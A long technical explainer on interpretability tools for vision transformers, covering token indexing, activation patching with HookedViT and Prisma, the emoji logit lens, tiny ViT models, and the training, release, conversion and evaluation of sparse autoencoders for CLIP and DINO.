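Register tokens cause the most misleading errors. DINOv2 places its four registers between CLS and the patches. Code that skips only CLS will look for row 3, column 5 at index 54, which is actually row 3, column 1, so every result lands four patches too far to the right. The code will also treat the registers as the first four patches of the top row. Trying to reshape the 260 vectors after CLS into a 16 × 16 grid raises an error that alerts the user, but keeping only the first 256 produces a plausible map that is wrong. timm records the number of non-patch tokens at the start of the sequence in `num_prefix_tokens`, and reading that number from the model is safer than hard-coding 1. AImageLab, a research group whose software includes a timm-style ViT, documents the same setting.

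Even in models with CLS, the position embeddings may not have a row for it. The ViT code in Vis4D, a computer-vision library, has an option to add position embeddings to the patches before attaching CLS. Row 0 of the position embeddings then belongs to the top-left patch, while row 0 of the residual stream belongs to CLS.

A model without CLS also needs another way to produce one output for the whole image. Average pooling takes the mean of the final patch vectors. SigLIP uses attention pooling, in which a learned query takes a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. The choice affects which activations can influence the output. In a ViT that classifies from CLS, changes to the patch tokens after the last attention step can't reach the output, because the last MLP works on each token separately and the head reads only CLS. With average pooling, the head reads only the mean of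 the final patch tokens, so each of 196 tokens contributes just 1/196 of its input. A script that patches the activation at position 0 will run on either kind of model, but on SigLIP it will change the token for the top-left patch of the image instead of CLS.

Video adds a time axis. Each V-JEPA token spans two frames, so time step 2 in the table means frames 4 and 5. All the tokens of one time step come before those of the next. In video encoders that do have a class token, such as Hugging Face's version of ViViT, every index shifts by one.

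### Tabby cat or Border collie

In her best-known demonstration, Joseph intervened on attention head 4 in layer 11, the last of 12 layers (heads and layers are both counted from 0). When she patched z at the CLS position, the model's prediction changed from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". According to Joseph, that vector collects information about the cat's ears and face from the image patches.

An experiment of this kind is short in HookedViT:

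```
model = HookedViT.from_pretrained("vit_base_patch32_224")
name = "blocks.11.attn.hook_z"            # image, token, head, 64 numbers

_, source = model.run_with_cache(dog_image)

def replace_head(z, hook):
    z[:, 0, 4, :] = source[name][:, 0, 4, :]    # token 0 is CLS
    return z

scores = model.run_with_hooks(cat_image, fwd_hooks=[(name, replace_head)])
```

The edit replaces 64 numbers. To ablate the head instead, the user sets the same slice to zero, which doesn't require a second image. Because this is the last layer, the head's output at the other 49 tokens doesn't affect the prediction, so editing only the CLS position has the same effect on the prediction as editing all 50.

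It is not entirely clear which version Joseph ran, since she lists the result under activation patching but also calls it "a minimum ablation". One of her open problems is whether the head makes the same decision for other images containing both cats and dogs, so the test picture probably had both animals, with this head shifting the prediction toward the cat.

A changed label after removing one head is less surprising if the model's original lead was small. Suppose the model scores "tabby cat" m points above "Border collie" and the head supplies Δ points of that lead. Removing the head changes the label whenever Δ is greater than m (ignoring the final MLP and normalisation, which also respond to the edit). In a picture with both animals, m may be small, so removing any one of several heads with modest contributions could change the label. In a picture of a cat alone, removing the same head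 might lower the lead from 8 points to 6 and leave the label as it was. The change in the difference between the two logits is therefore a better measure than the change of label, and is most useful when the experiment covers all 144 heads.

Using a pair of images, one of a cat and one of a dog, would test something slightly different. If replacing the head's output vector for the cat image with its vector for the dog image changes the prediction to "Border collie", then this head's output is sufficient to change the answer for that pair. But the vector carries everything the head took from the dog photo, which may include grass, a collar or the animal's pose. A single pair cannot separate these or show that the head treats other dogs the same way. To call it a cat–dog head, one would want many pairs with different breeds and backgrounds, and controls in which both photos show cats. Joseph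 put "Cat-Dog Decider Head" in quotation marks and left both its generality and the rest of the circuit as open problems.

There is also the matter of where the decision happens. A head in the last layer reads patch tokens that have already passed through 11 layers, so it may only deliver a result that earlier layers computed. Prisma's tool for looking at this is direct logit attribution, which uses the fact that the final CLS vector is a sum. If the running sum is made of pieces x_k, one from each attention step or MLP plus the starting vector, the score for class c is

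$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_k \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot (\mathbf{x}_k - \bar{x}_k)}{s} + \text{constant}$$

where w_c is the row of the head for class c, x̄_k is the mean of the entries of x_k, and γ and s are the learned scaling and the measured spread in the final layer norm. With s held at its value from the run, each piece has its own contribution to the score. In Joseph's example, the two animal classes begin to separate from "banana" at the eighth layer. Cat versus dog may well be a later and finer decision. The method counts only what a piece adds directly to the output, however, so a layer whose work consists of preparing information for later layers can score close to zero.

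### The emoji logit lens

For the emoji logit lens, Joseph treated each patch token as if it were the CLS token. She passed it through the classification head without further training and displayed the highest-scoring of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as an emoji at the patch's position in the image.

In a photo of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches were labelled "cat" and the toilet's "toilet". The result looks like a coarse segmentation map, which shows where each object is, although the model was trained only to give one label per image. Joseph connects this to work by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, who split CLIP's image representation by location to obtain segmentation masks. She found similar maps on other pictures, along with some odd labels. The centre of a green apple was labelled "bagel", and children in another photo were labelled "abaya", perhaps because of their ethnicity.

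Running the lens at each layer shows how the labels develop. In one example, the lens labeled the residual stream entering block 9 as a dog, then as a cat one block later. The earlier error may come from the head, since one fitted to layer 9 might have found the cat there. As an open problem, Joseph proposes testing this possibility with a "tuned lens", which trains a separate readout for each layer.

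Patch tokens decode into class names even though they are never trained to. One plausible reason is that all tokens share the same weights. A head that gathers evidence for "cat" and writes it into the CLS token will use the same matrices when a patch token attends to the cat. If patches of an animal mostly attend to one another, each collects the same "cat" vector, and the map appears as a by-product.

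At the final layer, this decodability can only be a by-product, because the patch states there have no path to the output of a model that classifies from CLS. A user could confirm this with a hook on `blocks.11.attn.hook_pattern` that changes rows 1 to 49 and leaves row 0 alone. The final map would change, possibly beyond recognition, while the 1,000 class scores stayed the same. In earlier layers the patch tokens do feed into the prediction, but that does not mean the model uses the part of them that decodes as a class name. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether ViTs must exhibit "patch-decoding interpretability".

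The lens is also limited by its vocabulary, since it always returns an ImageNet class, even when none fits. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", as Joseph points out, and few of these are ImageNet classes. ImageNet's own labels can't be used to check the lens patch by patch, because they describe whole photographs. A photograph of a man eating a burrito is labeled "burrito", though it also shows his shirt and the cutlery on the table. Rob Graham, a Prisma contributor, used the segmentation model SAM to make masks for the objects in ImageNet images. With these, researchers can count how often a patch's label matches the object under it instead of judging from a few attractive pictures.

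### Heads that follow the grid

Prisma's attention viewer displays a head's 50 × 50 attention table next to the image. Joseph saw strongly geometric patterns in the first layer and named three of its heads the Corner Head, the Edges Head and the Modulus Head. She suggests that such specialisation may be a general property of vision transformers, including those trained only to classify.

She also calls the patterns emergent, because a flattened list of patches does not say where rows end. The learned position embeddings give a fairly simple account of how a first-layer head could do this. Leave out layer normalisation and write each token as e + p, the patch's content plus its position embedding. Let A be the head's query matrix times the transpose of its key matrix. The score with which token i attends to token j is then proportional to

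$$(\mathbf{e}_i + \mathbf{p}_i)^\top A\,(\mathbf{e}_j + \mathbf{p}_j) = \mathbf{e}_i^\top A\,\mathbf{e}_j + \mathbf{e}_i^\top A\,\mathbf{p}_j + \mathbf{p}_i^\top A\,\mathbf{e}_j + \mathbf{p}_i^\top A\,\mathbf{p}_j$$

The last term does not depend on the image, so a head in which it dominates will produce the same attention pattern for every image. On a 7 × 7 grid, adjacent patches in the same column are seven positions apart, so a head that attends along columns produces stripes at intervals of seven. This is presumably the source of the name "Modulus". The model still had to learn embeddings that make this pattern possible, but the head needs no information about edges or corners in the image.

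This account is easy to test with the hooks, either by averaging `blocks.0.attn.hook_attn_scores` over a few hundred images to see how much of each head's table stays the same, or by replacing the photo with plain grey to see whether the figure remains. Joseph identified the heads by looking at them, which is a reasonable way to find candidates. She also noticed that the scores before the softmax were sometimes easier to interpret than the attention pattern. Those scores need careful interpretation because the model's later computation uses the pattern. The softmax exaggerates large scores and nearly erases small ones, so a clear figure among the low scores may have hardly any effect.

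### Nine small vision transformers

Yash Vadi and Praneet Suresh trained nine tiny ViTs on ImageNet for Prisma, as equivalents of the one-layer language models in TransformerLens. They are nicknamed "ViT mice", after the laboratory animal. Eight use 16-pixel patches and have one to four layers, with and without MLPs. The library's README gives their accuracy and that of similar models trained on dSprites, a synthetic dataset of simple shapes.

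| Layers | Prisma's size name | ImageNet, attention and MLP (top-1 / top-5) | ImageNet, attention only (top-1 / top-5) | dSprites, attention and MLP | dSprites, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tiny | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.459 |
| 2 | base | 0.23 / 0.44 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.996 | 0.685 |
| 3 | small | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.35 | 1.000 | 0.774 |
| 4 | medium | 0.33 / 0.56 | 0.17 / 0.36 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

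(The names are a trap for anyone used to the standard sizes: "base" here has two layers, and "small" is larger than "base".)

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so the one-layer model with an MLP has learned a good deal at 16%, although it is a poor classifier. The attention-only models hardly improve beyond two layers, while each extra layer adds at least five percentage points in the models with MLPs. This comparison does not isolate the effect of MLPs, because they also make a model much larger. In the standard design, an MLP has about twice as many weights as the attention step next to it.

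These models are appealing because a researcher can trace their whole computation. In a one-layer model without an MLP, CLS receives information from the image only once. Up to the scale of the final layer norm, each class score is a constant plus one term for every patch and head. Each term is the attention weight from CLS to the patch times the patch's value vector, carried through the output matrix and dotted with the classifier's weights for that class. A researcher can list all of these terms for a photo. With two layers, patches can exchange information first, and the list becomes much longer. Induction heads appear in language models with two or more layers, and Joseph asks whether images have anything like them. The counterpart is not obvious, because patches have no "next" token to predict.

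The ninth ImageNet model, which uses 32-pixel patches for the browser viewer, has three layers. Its accuracy is 0.22 top-1 and 0.42 top-5, compared with 0.28 and 0.51 for the three-layer model with smaller patches. Its training checkpoints are available too, so researchers can study when a pattern first appears. It is not yet known which findings from any of these models apply to a 12-layer ViT that works well, and the large gap in accuracy suggests that the bigger model does much that the small ones do not.

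### Prisma since 2024

When Joseph and colleagues published their paper on Prisma in 2025, the library gave access to more than 75 vision and video transformers and had added code for training sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A README from March 2025 lists seven contributors, up from four in the 2024 README, and gives the code's licence as MIT, which is permissive. Prisma's Hugging Face page lists 372 models, including the toy ViTs and many sparse autoencoders.

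Users need to know which version of Prisma they have. The March 2025 README offers a PyPI package, which it describes as tested and stable, and newer source code that may not be fully tested. The PyPI page for release 0.1.4, which was out by September 2024, documents an older way of loading models, with classes called `BaseViT` and `PretrainedModel`, and lists activation caching as in progress. A tutorial written for the current source may call functions that don't exist in that release. For published work, it makes sense to record the exact commit, since hook names and loading options can change between versions.

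*IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to line orientation, counts Prisma with TransformerLens and NNsight as "now standard infrastructure in the field". *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for text-to-image models, describes Prisma's role for vision as analogous to that of TransformerLens, but says that toolkits for vision and multimodal models are newer and less unified than those for language. Such remarks in related-work sections show that Prisma is well known, but they are little evidence of how many people run it or how actively anyone maintains it.

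*Seeing Through Circuits* is better evidence that researchers use Prisma. It compares its own circuit-finding method with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection between components. That technique came from language models, and the paper builds on Prisma's code to adapt it to vision transformers. The experiments cover a supervised ViT-B and an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, which would have needed separate hook code in 2023.

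The two models' numbers are not comparable, even though the models share an interface. The paper's method extracts a circuit by removing connections that score below a threshold, which ranges from about 0.0005 to 0.001 for OpenCLIP and from 0.016 to 0.072 for the supervised model. The thresholds probably differ because the outputs have different scales, since the supervised model produces class scores and OpenCLIP produces a vector that researchers compare with text. A hook name such as `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` refers to the same place in both models, but the user still has to decide what counts as a large effect in each.

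## Training and releasing dictionaries for vision models, 2024 to 2025

HookedViT makes it easy to read a residual-stream vector from any layer. Breaking that vector down into latents also requires a sparse autoencoder, which must be trained separately for each model and each location in it. In 2024, several researchers trained sparse autoencoders for CLIP, mostly one layer at a time. In 2025, Prisma released sparse autoencoders for all twelve layers of two models.

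### The first CLIP dictionaries

Hugo Fry trained one of the first SAEs on a vision transformer in early 2024, using images from ImageNet. He chose the class token's residual stream at a late layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 because he wanted latents that describe the whole image. The dictionary had 65,536 latents, 64 for each of the model's 1,024 dimensions. Fry published his training code and a web app that shows which images activate each latent most strongly.

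Most of the latents almost never fired, and their encoder directions were nearly identical. A second dictionary, a quarter of the size, had much the same problem. Fry suspected that ImageNet was too narrow, since 118 of its 1,000 classes are dogs. He planned to move to a larger dataset and then to train on patch tokens at every layer, as part of Prisma.

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, worked at the very end of the encoder. His SAE reads the final image embedding of ViT-bigG-14, a large OpenCLIP model, which is one vector of 1,280 numbers per image. The image generator Kandinsky 2.2 can turn such a vector back into a picture, so Daujotas could change a latent and look at the result. The reconstruction lost some visual detail, so he added the SAE's error back after each edit. If an edit changes the latents from z to z′, the new embedding is

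$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z}') + \big(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z})\big) = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

An edit to one latent therefore just adds a multiple of that latent's direction to the original embedding.

Daujotas trained an SAE with 163,840 latents on 1.4 million ImageNet embeddings. Only about 58,000 of the latents ever activated, and he thought the SAE might be undertrained. He released the weights, a notebook for trying edits and a browsable library of the live latents. A later version used a more varied set of 5 million images from LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned images from the web. It had half as many latents, and about 26% of them were dead.

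Neither Fry's SAE nor Daujotas's can say where in the image a latent is active, because each reads a single vector per image. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, addressed this with PatchSAE. It reads all 197 tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16 at the output of the 11th of 12 layers and has 49,152 latents. The activations of one latent across the 14 × 14 patches form a rough map of where its concept appears. To score a whole image, Lim and colleagues count the tokens on which latent s exceeds a small threshold τ, which they set to 0.2:

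$$a_i[s] = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big(h_{i,j}[s] > \tau\big)$$

where h is the latent's activation at token j of image i. This score favours concepts that cover a large area. A latent for grass can easily outscore one for the small bird standing on it.

The team trained on 2,621,440 ImageNet samples, about two passes through the dataset. At 197 tokens per image, this is about 516 million vectors. They also trained comparison SAEs at layers 2, 5 and 8, and released code, weights and an interactive demo for PatchSAE.

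*A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* introduced CLIP-Scope, a set of eight Top-K SAEs for different layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, each with K = 32 and 65,536 latents. Each was trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million LAION-2B images. CLIP-Scope is named after Gemma Scope, a suite for language models, and was meant to save other researchers from having to train their own SAEs. The announcement gives the expansion factor, the number of latents per input dimension, as 16, but the residual stream of ViT-L has 1,024 dimensions, so 65,536 latents make it 64. The weights are on Hugging Face, along with checkpoints from roughly every 100 million tokens of training, and there is a PyPI package for running them.

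### Prisma's suite

Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 trained SAEs with their 2025 paper on Prisma, covering all twelve layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO ViT-B. Some use a ReLU with an L1 penalty, called "vanilla" in Prisma, and others use the Top-K rule. The team also trained separate SAEs on all tokens, CLS only and patch tokens only. The release includes transcoders for CLIP as well.

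A researcher who wants to know why CLIP matched an image to a caption can start with the CLS dictionaries, because CLIP computes its output from that token. Patch dictionaries are better for finding where a concept appears, but at the last layer they describe states that CLIP never uses for its output, as explained in the previous section. An all-token SAE uses the same latents for both kinds of token, so it can show whether a latent that fires on a dog's face also fires on CLS.

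Prisma's older *sae_clip* repository already held CLIP checkpoints, with one folder for all layers and another for layer 6. The Prisma group also used CLIP dictionaries in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), for example suppressing latents for blond hair to improve a gender classifier.

The CLIP model in the suite is OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 with weights trained on the DataComp dataset. The activations of OpenAI's original ViT-B/32 have the same dimensions, so Prisma's SAEs will run on them without an error. But the two models were trained separately, and there is no reason to expect a direction in one model's dictionary to mean anything in the other.

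### How the training works

Each SAE has 64 latents for each of its 768 input dimensions, or 49,152 in total. The encoder and decoder each have 768 × 49,152 weights, about 37.7 million, for a total of 75.5 million. That is nearly as many as the vision transformer has, about 88 million. With biases, one SAE takes up 302.2 megabytes at four bytes per number, and a set for twelve layers takes up 3.6 gigabytes. *CytoSAE Checkpoint* (Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which is for images of blood cells, is also 302.2 megabytes, so it probably has the same dimensions.

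Training starts with random decoder directions and copies them into the encoder, transposed:

$$W_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$$

Each latent initially responds to vectors that point in the same direction as the one it adds to the reconstruction. The two matrices then train separately and can become different. Without this initialization, a latent might start out responding to one direction while adding an unrelated one. Training would then have to correct the mismatch, and more latents might stop firing. A reader of Daujotas's post recommended the same initialization, together with Top-K, to avoid his 105,000 dead latents.

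A dead latent is hard to revive because a ReLU has zero gradient when its input is negative. If a latent never fires, ordinary training never changes it. Ghost gradients, a method from Anthropic, give these latents a separate task. Let e = x − x̂ be the error that the active latents leave behind, and let D be the set of latents that have not fired for a long time. The method replaces their ReLU with an exponential, which is always positive, and asks them to predict the error:

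$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = c\,W_{\text{dec}}^{D}\exp(\mathbf{a}_D), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} \propto \lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2^2$$

Here a_D holds the latents' values before the activation function, and c scales the prediction to half the length of the error. The training code adds this loss to the usual one. The added loss pushes dead latents toward what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and it stops applying to a latent once that latent fires again.

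The remaining choices, such as the learning rate and the L1 coefficient λ, need trial and error. Prisma's team ran sweeps over training settings, and many repositories have "imagenet-sweep" in their names. Lim and colleagues' tests on CLS vectors from ViT-L/14 give an idea of which settings matter:

| Setting changed | Value | Reconstruction error (MSE) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 coefficient | 0 | 0.0000 | 17,570.6 |
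| | 0.00008 | 0.0026 | 29.5 |
| | 0.0008 | 0.0069 | 5.6 |
| Expansion factor | 32 | 0.0028 | 35.7 |
| | 64 | 0.0026 | 29.5 |
| | 128 | 0.0025 | 28.4 |
| Ghost gradients | on | 0.0026 | 29.5 |
| | off | 0.0026 | 19.4 |

The sparsity penalty had by far the largest effect. Quadrupling the dictionary size reduced the error only slightly, which fits Fry's impression that his dictionary was too large. The result may differ for patch tokens, which are more varied. On ViT-B/16, adding the patch tokens to the training set raised L0 from 25.2 to 148.6 with the same λ.

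Prisma's model cards record the settings of individual runs. *CLIP-B-32 Sparse Autoencoder x64 vanilla* (Joseph, 2024) describes an all-token ReLU SAE for layer 9. Training used a learning rate of 0.0004, with a 200-step warmup and cosine decay, and a λ of 0.0001. On average, 122 latents are active per token.

The cards don't always match the paper, and some are internally inconsistent. Joseph's card lists 10 epochs (passes through the training images), while the paper gives one. The 10 may have been an upper limit that the run never reached. Another card, *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, describes a CLS-only SAE for layer 11 with λ = 0.3. But it also lists an L1 loss of 0, a total loss equal to the reconstruction error and an L0 of exactly 64, which suggests a Top-K SAE with K = 64. In that case, λ had no effect. One repository is called `imagenet-sweep-vanilla-x64-all_patches_11-hook_resid_post-64.0-78`.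 The last two numbers are probably L0 and explained variance in percent, and an L0 of exactly 64.0 would be unlikely for the ReLU SAE that "vanilla" implies. Users can check the activation function in the configuration file.

### How much data is one pass through ImageNet?

ImageNet's training set has 1,281,167 images. For ViT-B/32, with 50 tokens per image, one epoch produces

$$1{,}281{,}167 \times 50 \approx 64.1 \text{ million tokens}$$

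but only 1.28 million of these are class tokens. An all-token SAE thus has about 1,300 training vectors for each of its 49,152 latents, and a CLS-only SAE has 26. (For a DINO model with 16-pixel patches, an epoch has 252 million tokens but no more class tokens than before.)

One epoch is very little training for a CLS-only SAE. At the batch size of 4,096 listed on the layer-11 card, it would last 313 steps, compared with 15,639 for the all-token version. The card also lists 200 warm-up steps, so the learning rate would be rising for almost two thirds of the CLS-only run.

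The CLS-only runs were evidently longer. The layer-11 card lists 110,178,304 training images, or 86 passes through ImageNet, and the *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* for layer 9 lists 122,875,904, or about 96 passes. The layer-11 run took just under five hours, or roughly 6,200 images per second. That is fast for loading photographs and running them through CLIP, so the count may be worth checking.

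Extra passes give the optimizer more steps but no new images. If a concept appears in one of every 20,000 images, the SAE trains on the same 64 examples in every pass. It could learn something those 64 images share by chance, such as a type of background, instead of the concept. This matters less for common features. The obvious remedy would be to train on more images, as with Daujotas's later SAE and CLIP-Scope.

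The all-token count also overstates the amount of information, because 49 similar patches from one image are much less informative than 49 different images. CLS makes up only 2% of the tokens (0.5% on ViT-B/16), so an all-token SAE can reconstruct it badly with little effect on the average loss. Anyone studying CLIP's final output should therefore check the reconstruction error for CLS separately, even if the SAE's overall score is good.

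Researchers who commented on Fry's work were surprised that a million vectors were enough to train an SAE on CLIP. They had used about a thousand times as many to train SAEs on small language models.

### Other training code and weights

Samuel Stevens and colleagues at Ohio State University built saev, which runs the vision model over a dataset, saves the activations to disk, and then trains SAEs from the saved files. Comparing twenty settings therefore takes one run of the vision model instead of twenty, though saving the activations has no benefit when training a single SAE for one epoch. The files are large. One layer of ViT-B/32 takes 197 gigabytes for all of ImageNet at four bytes per number, and one layer of ViT-B/16 takes 775 gigabytes.

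OSU NLP Group's *Inference* guide explains how to use the released saev weights, with an SAE for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 as its example. The file's address gives the number of latents as "24K", presumably 768 × 32 = 24,576, which is half as many as in PatchSAE. The user downloads a single file, `sae.pt`, and loads it with saev's code.

Overcomplete, from Thomas Fel and colleagues, is a toolbox for learning dictionaries. The user supplies a table of activations and chooses a method, either one of several kinds of SAE or an older technique such as non-negative matrix factorization. It depends less on one model's hook names than Prisma does, and suits researchers who want to compare methods on the same activations. Fel also worked on *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025), which trained SAEs on the embeddings of CLIP,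 SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. Images and text share these embedding spaces, so one SAE latent can respond to both.

The sae-for-vlm repository contains the code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2026). Its checkpoints are on Hugging Face, and a short script downloads them all. Pach and colleagues put their SAEs into CLIP's vision encoder and used them to change the text that LLaVA, a vision-language model, writes about an image. The code is therefore a good starting point for people interested in the language output, while Prisma has better tools for studying the vision model on its own.

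*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* introduced MSAE, a "Matryoshka" SAE that learns a hierarchy of latents. One released file contains an MSAE with 6,144 latents for the 768-dimensional image embedding of CLIP ViT-L/14. According to the filename, it was trained on 2,905,936 images from CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images. A second file contains scores for how well each latent matches each of 20,000 words, so a user can find a likely name for a latent without first looking through the images that activate it most.

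*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) released dictionaries for two newer encoders, DINOv3 and the medical-image model BiomedParse. The DINOv3 file lists dictionary sizes from 128 to 8,192, all far smaller than Prisma's. These dictionaries may suit medical scans well but may not cover the range of objects in ordinary photographs. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng, 2026) trained 60 SAEs on the same ImageNet images with five ViT-B models, mainly to compare how the choice of vision model affects the result. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on all the layers of a ViT and published code for following their features from one layer to the next.

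### Loading the weights elsewhere

| Release | Vision model | Layers and tokens | Training images | Latents | Files and licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fry | CLIP ViT-L/14 | one late layer; CLS | ImageNet | 65,536 | training code and web app |
| Daujotas, first version | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG-14 | final image embedding | 1.4 million from ImageNet | 163,840 | `.pth` with `model.py`; "open source" |
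| PatchSAE | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 11th of 12 layers; all tokens | ImageNet, about two passes | 49,152 | code, weights and demo |
| CLIP-Scope | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | eight layers; all tokens | 4.5 million from LAION-2B | 65,536 | Hugging Face weights and PyPI package |
| Prisma | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO ViT-B | all 12 layers; all tokens, CLS or patches | ImageNet | 49,152 | `.pt` with `config.json`; MIT for the code |
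| saev (example) | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | patches; the guide to recording activations uses the second-to-last layer | ImageNet | about 24,000 | `sae.pt` |
| MSAE (example) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | final image embedding | 2.9 million from CC3M | 6,144 | `.pth` and word scores |

The licence for the weights is often less clear than the one for the code. Hugging Face reads a model's licence from a metadata block at the top of its card, and Prisma's card for the layer-11 CLS SAE has none. Anyone who wants to redistribute these weights should ask the developers rather than assume Prisma's MIT licence covers them.

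Weights from one library generally do not load directly in another. The files contain similar matrices, but the libraries give them different names and store different settings with them. Daujotas's repository, *clip-sae-128* by gytdau, has an 839-megabyte file of half-precision numbers and a separate `model.py` that defines the SAE. The checkpoint in lowlorenz's *vit-sae-26gbnkcl-be725c0e-lorenz_clip_b_l0*, trained with Prisma, contains an object of Prisma's configuration class, so Python needs Prisma installed to load it. Recent versions of PyTorch also do not load unfamiliar classes by default, because loading them can run arbitrary code. If the source is trustworthy, the simplest solution is to open the file once with Prisma installed and save only the tensors and settings.

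The conversion itself is mostly bookkeeping. Some libraries store a matrix as 768 × 49,152 and others as 49,152 × 768. They also handle biases differently. Prisma and PatchSAE subtract a bias from the activation before encoding it, but another library may expect only a bias after the matrix multiplication. The two forms are equivalent:

$$W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})$$

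The decoder still has to add b_pre at the end. If the training code also subtracted the dataset's mean or divided every vector by a fixed number, the user can merge those steps into the weights in the same way. Rescaling each vector by its own length can't be merged, so the new code has to repeat that step if the training code used it. A Top-K SAE also needs the right K. Prisma's Hugging Face page has a model named `CLIP_ViT_bigG_SAE_adapted`, which suggests the developers have already converted at least one outside SAE, possibly Daujotas's.

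Layer numbers can also cause mistakes. PatchSAE's layer 11 is the second-to-last of 12, counting from 1, so its activations are at `blocks.10.hook_resid_post` in Prisma. The SAE would also run on `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` and produce plausible latents, but from the wrong layer. Lim and colleagues also give the layer as 11 for ViT-L/14, although that model has 24 layers and Fry described his layer as a late one. They may mean the second-to-last layer there too. MSAE and Daujotas's SAE take the vector after CLIP's final projection as input, not the residual stream.

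A good test is to run the converted SAE on a few hundred ImageNet images and compare its L0 and explained variance with the model card. For Joseph's layer-9 SAE, these should be close to 122 and 77%. If L0 is in the thousands or the explained variance is negative, the likely causes are a missing bias, the wrong layer or the wrong version of CLIP.

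## What the released dictionaries showed when they were measured, 2025 to 2026

Joseph and colleagues published evaluation tables with Prisma's SAEs, covering reconstruction quality, sparsity, the losses with and without the SAE, and the share of latents that ever fire. They were surprised that their CLIP dictionaries use far more latents per token than dictionaries for language models, and that some reconstructions lower the model's loss. Both results depend considerably on how the team measured them.

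### Five hundred latents on one patch

The tables show over 500 active latents per patch token in CLIP ViT-B/32, compared with 12 to 74 per token in SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Both models have 12 layers and represent each token as a vector of 768 numbers, so they are easy to compare. At 500 active latents, the sparse description of a patch is about two thirds as long as the vector it describes.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, by much of the same team, reports 300 to 700 active latents for patch tokens and 20 to 50 for GPT-2 tokens. It puts the difference at 3 to 14 times, but these ranges imply 6 times (300 against 50) to 35 times (700 against 20). In every layer, patches near the centre of the image have more active latents than those at the edge. The class token starts out about as sparse as a GPT-2 token and becomes denser around layers 6 and 7.

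Several things could make patches look so dense:

- A patch may simply contain more than a word fragment does. One 32 × 32 patch can show an ear, some fur, a shadow and part of a sofa. The higher counts at the centre fit this, since photographers tend to put their subject there.
- Some patch tokens also carry information about the whole image, as Darcet and colleagues found in other models. The steering study links the wide spread of its counts to such high-norm tokens. But a few outliers cannot explain a high count on nearly every patch.
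- The sparsity penalty may have been too weak. L0 depends heavily on λ, as the tests by Lim and colleagues showed. Prisma's own layer-9 SAE averages only 122 active latents per token, with 77% of the variance explained.
- The dictionaries may be undertrained after a single pass through ImageNet. A dictionary that lacks the right direction for a concept has to approximate it with several others.

The last two would be facts about the SAEs, not about vision. A single pair of L0 values can't separate them from the first two. That would take plotting L0 against explained variance for both models and comparing the curves at the same reconstruction quality.

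Joseph and colleagues also adjust for input length. GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens and CLIP ViT-B/32 takes 50, about a twentieth as many, so they divide 500 by 20 and get 25. That is within GPT-2's range, so the difference seems to disappear.

This calculation compares a whole image with a whole page of text. An image with 500 active latents on each of 50 tokens has 25,000 activations, and spreading them over 1,024 positions gives about 25 each. The comparison would be fair if the question were how many activations a complete input produces, and if one photograph were equivalent to 1,024 tokens of text, but there is no particular reason to choose that length. With a 50-token prompt, the ratio would be 1 and the count would stay at 500. Someone who wants to understand one patch still has 500 latents to look at.

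The paper's second conversion divides 122,631 by 256 to get about 479. Each dictionary has only 49,152 latents, so 122,631 must be a total over many tokens. If 256 is the number of tokens, 479 is an ordinary per-token average and should be compared with the 500, not the 25.

The unadjusted comparison is therefore better for interpretability, and it shows that these CLIP dictionaries are much denser. It is still unclear how much of the gap comes from images themselves.

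### Reconstructions that lower the loss

The second surprise is that cross-entropy recovered sometimes exceeds 100%. For the Top-K SAE trained on class tokens at CLIP's layer 11, it is

$$\frac{6.9086 - 6.7578}{6.9086 - 6.7622} = \frac{0.1508}{0.1464} \approx 103\%$$

Next to the DINO example from the first section, the losses look like this:

| | CLIP, layer 11, Top-K, CLS only | DINO, layer 7 |
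|---|---|---|
| Loss of the intact model | 6.7622 | 1.8854 |
| Loss with the SAE's reconstruction | 6.7578 | 1.8694 |
| Loss with the activation set to zero | 6.9086 | 7.1694 |
| Cross-entropy recovered | 103.0% | 100.3% |
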